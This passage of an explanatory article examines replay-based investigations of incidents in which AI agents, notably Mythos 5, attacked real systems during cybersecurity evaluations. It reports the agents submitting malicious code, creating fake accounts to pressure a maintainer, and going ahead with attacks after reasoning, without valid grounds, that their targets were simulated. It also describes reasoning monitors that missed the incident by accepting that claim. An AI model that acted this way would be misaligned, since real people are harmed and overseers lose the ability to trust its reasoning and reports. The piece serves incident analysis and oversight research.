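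The model's answers to follow-up questions at different points support this. Shortly after it settled on the upload, the model acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and later approached zero. It rose again to about 40% after the second of two times the system condensed the earlier record to save space. An investigator who examined only the late actions would have found a model that seemed sure it was in a simulation and missed how that apparent certainty developed.

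Some steps in the run also look harmless on their own. When the investigators asked the model about action 81, it replied that registering an account was not itself the harmful act. An accurate explanation of that action alone could fail to reveal that the account was part of an attack.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond completing the exercise. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task. This conclusion draws on the whole record, but it also depends on the investigators having thought of the relevant alternative explanations.

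Comparing the runs showed that similar incidents can have different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. For Mythos 5, clues that the target was real made no clear difference. A developer who knew only that both models had attacked real systems might have tried the same remedy for both.

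A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, stopped its attack in the recorded run as soon as it identified the target as real. It continued the attack in most of the replays, so its stopping in the recorded run may have been luck.

The investigation did not establish where the biased reasoning came from. Anthropic found examples of it in its training data, but these did not become more common as training went on. More alignment training reduced the problem but did not reveal its cause. Tools for reading the models' internal activations gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

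### How the AI Security Institute replayed its own incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and traced them to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, and notes that the safety filters were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

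In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm. AISI then reran the model in simulated copies of the evaluation and asked it about the scope of the task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar ones.

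This makes it less likely that the original attack was a fluke. It also rules out the simplest explanation, that the model could not recognize that real people might be harmed. The reason it attacked anyway is still uncertain. One possibility is that the question itself prompts the model to consider harm that it ignores while working on the task.

### Is the agent's written reasoning an explanation?

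A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, but that reasoning may not be enough to explain its actions. Going by its written reasoning in the Mythos 5 run, the model went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation. The replays cast doubt on this explanation, because the model became much more likely to write that its target might be real, yet went ahead just as often.

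That result may mean that the stated belief had little influence on the action, or that the added signs left enough doubt for the model to continue. The second interpretation has some support, since a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original upload. The written reasoning was therefore probably relevant, but it was a poor guide to how much evidence would change the model's behaviour.

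What a model writes can also depend on who it expects to read it. When Anthropic described the answer to a follow-up question as a private note, the share of answers that admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic also cautions that models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions. An investigator has no obvious way to notice such an omission, although they can check a false statement against the record.

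*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes a plausible rationale, which only has to be coherent, from an explanation, which has to track what produced the decision. The paper is about language models' accounts of human decisions, but its proposed test also suits an agent's account of its own decisions. The test is that evidence for an explanation should be something a merely plausible story would fail to produce. Such evidence can come from editing the record and rerunning the agent, but not from judging whether the reasoning sounds convincing.

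Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other main incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation is simulated.

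Written reasoning is still useful. Anthropic trusts it, along with answers to follow-up questions, more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting it. The investigators also got most of the hypotheses they tested from it.

### What a replay cannot settle

Replays have their own weaknesses. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model made up the tools' responses, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned. The edited runs also kept everything the model had done before the point where the replay began. A replay from action 67 therefore measures how readily the model continues what it was already doing, which it may do partly because its earlier actions are still in the record.

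Starting again from the beginning avoids this problem, but models may then recognize that the environment is simulated. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

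Even if investigators can restore the agent exactly for a replay, they also have to assume how chance events would have turned out after a different action. A language model's next words are partly random, so a single replay shows only one possible continuation. It is more useful to measure the share of continuations that end in harm, as with the internal model that stopped in the recorded run but not in most of the others.

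Explaining one run also doesn't rule out different behavior in another. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of AISI's 43 runs, so an evaluator who picked one at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been nearly 7% at the 95% confidence level, and that limit would apply only to the same kind of test. A formal proof about a small decision tree can cover every state in a model of the task, but a large language model has no such tree to check.

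A good explanation can still improve the next round of testing. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and it expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

Explanations of this kind take time, which matters for anyone who has to report an incident quickly. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and published the investigation of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic took six weeks to correct its July account, and says it had limited the first analysis to disclose the incidents promptly. A report due within days can describe what an agent did and who was affected, but any explanation of why the agent did it would usually have to rely on the agent's own reasoning. Relying on that reasoning led Anthropic to its first, mistaken explanation.
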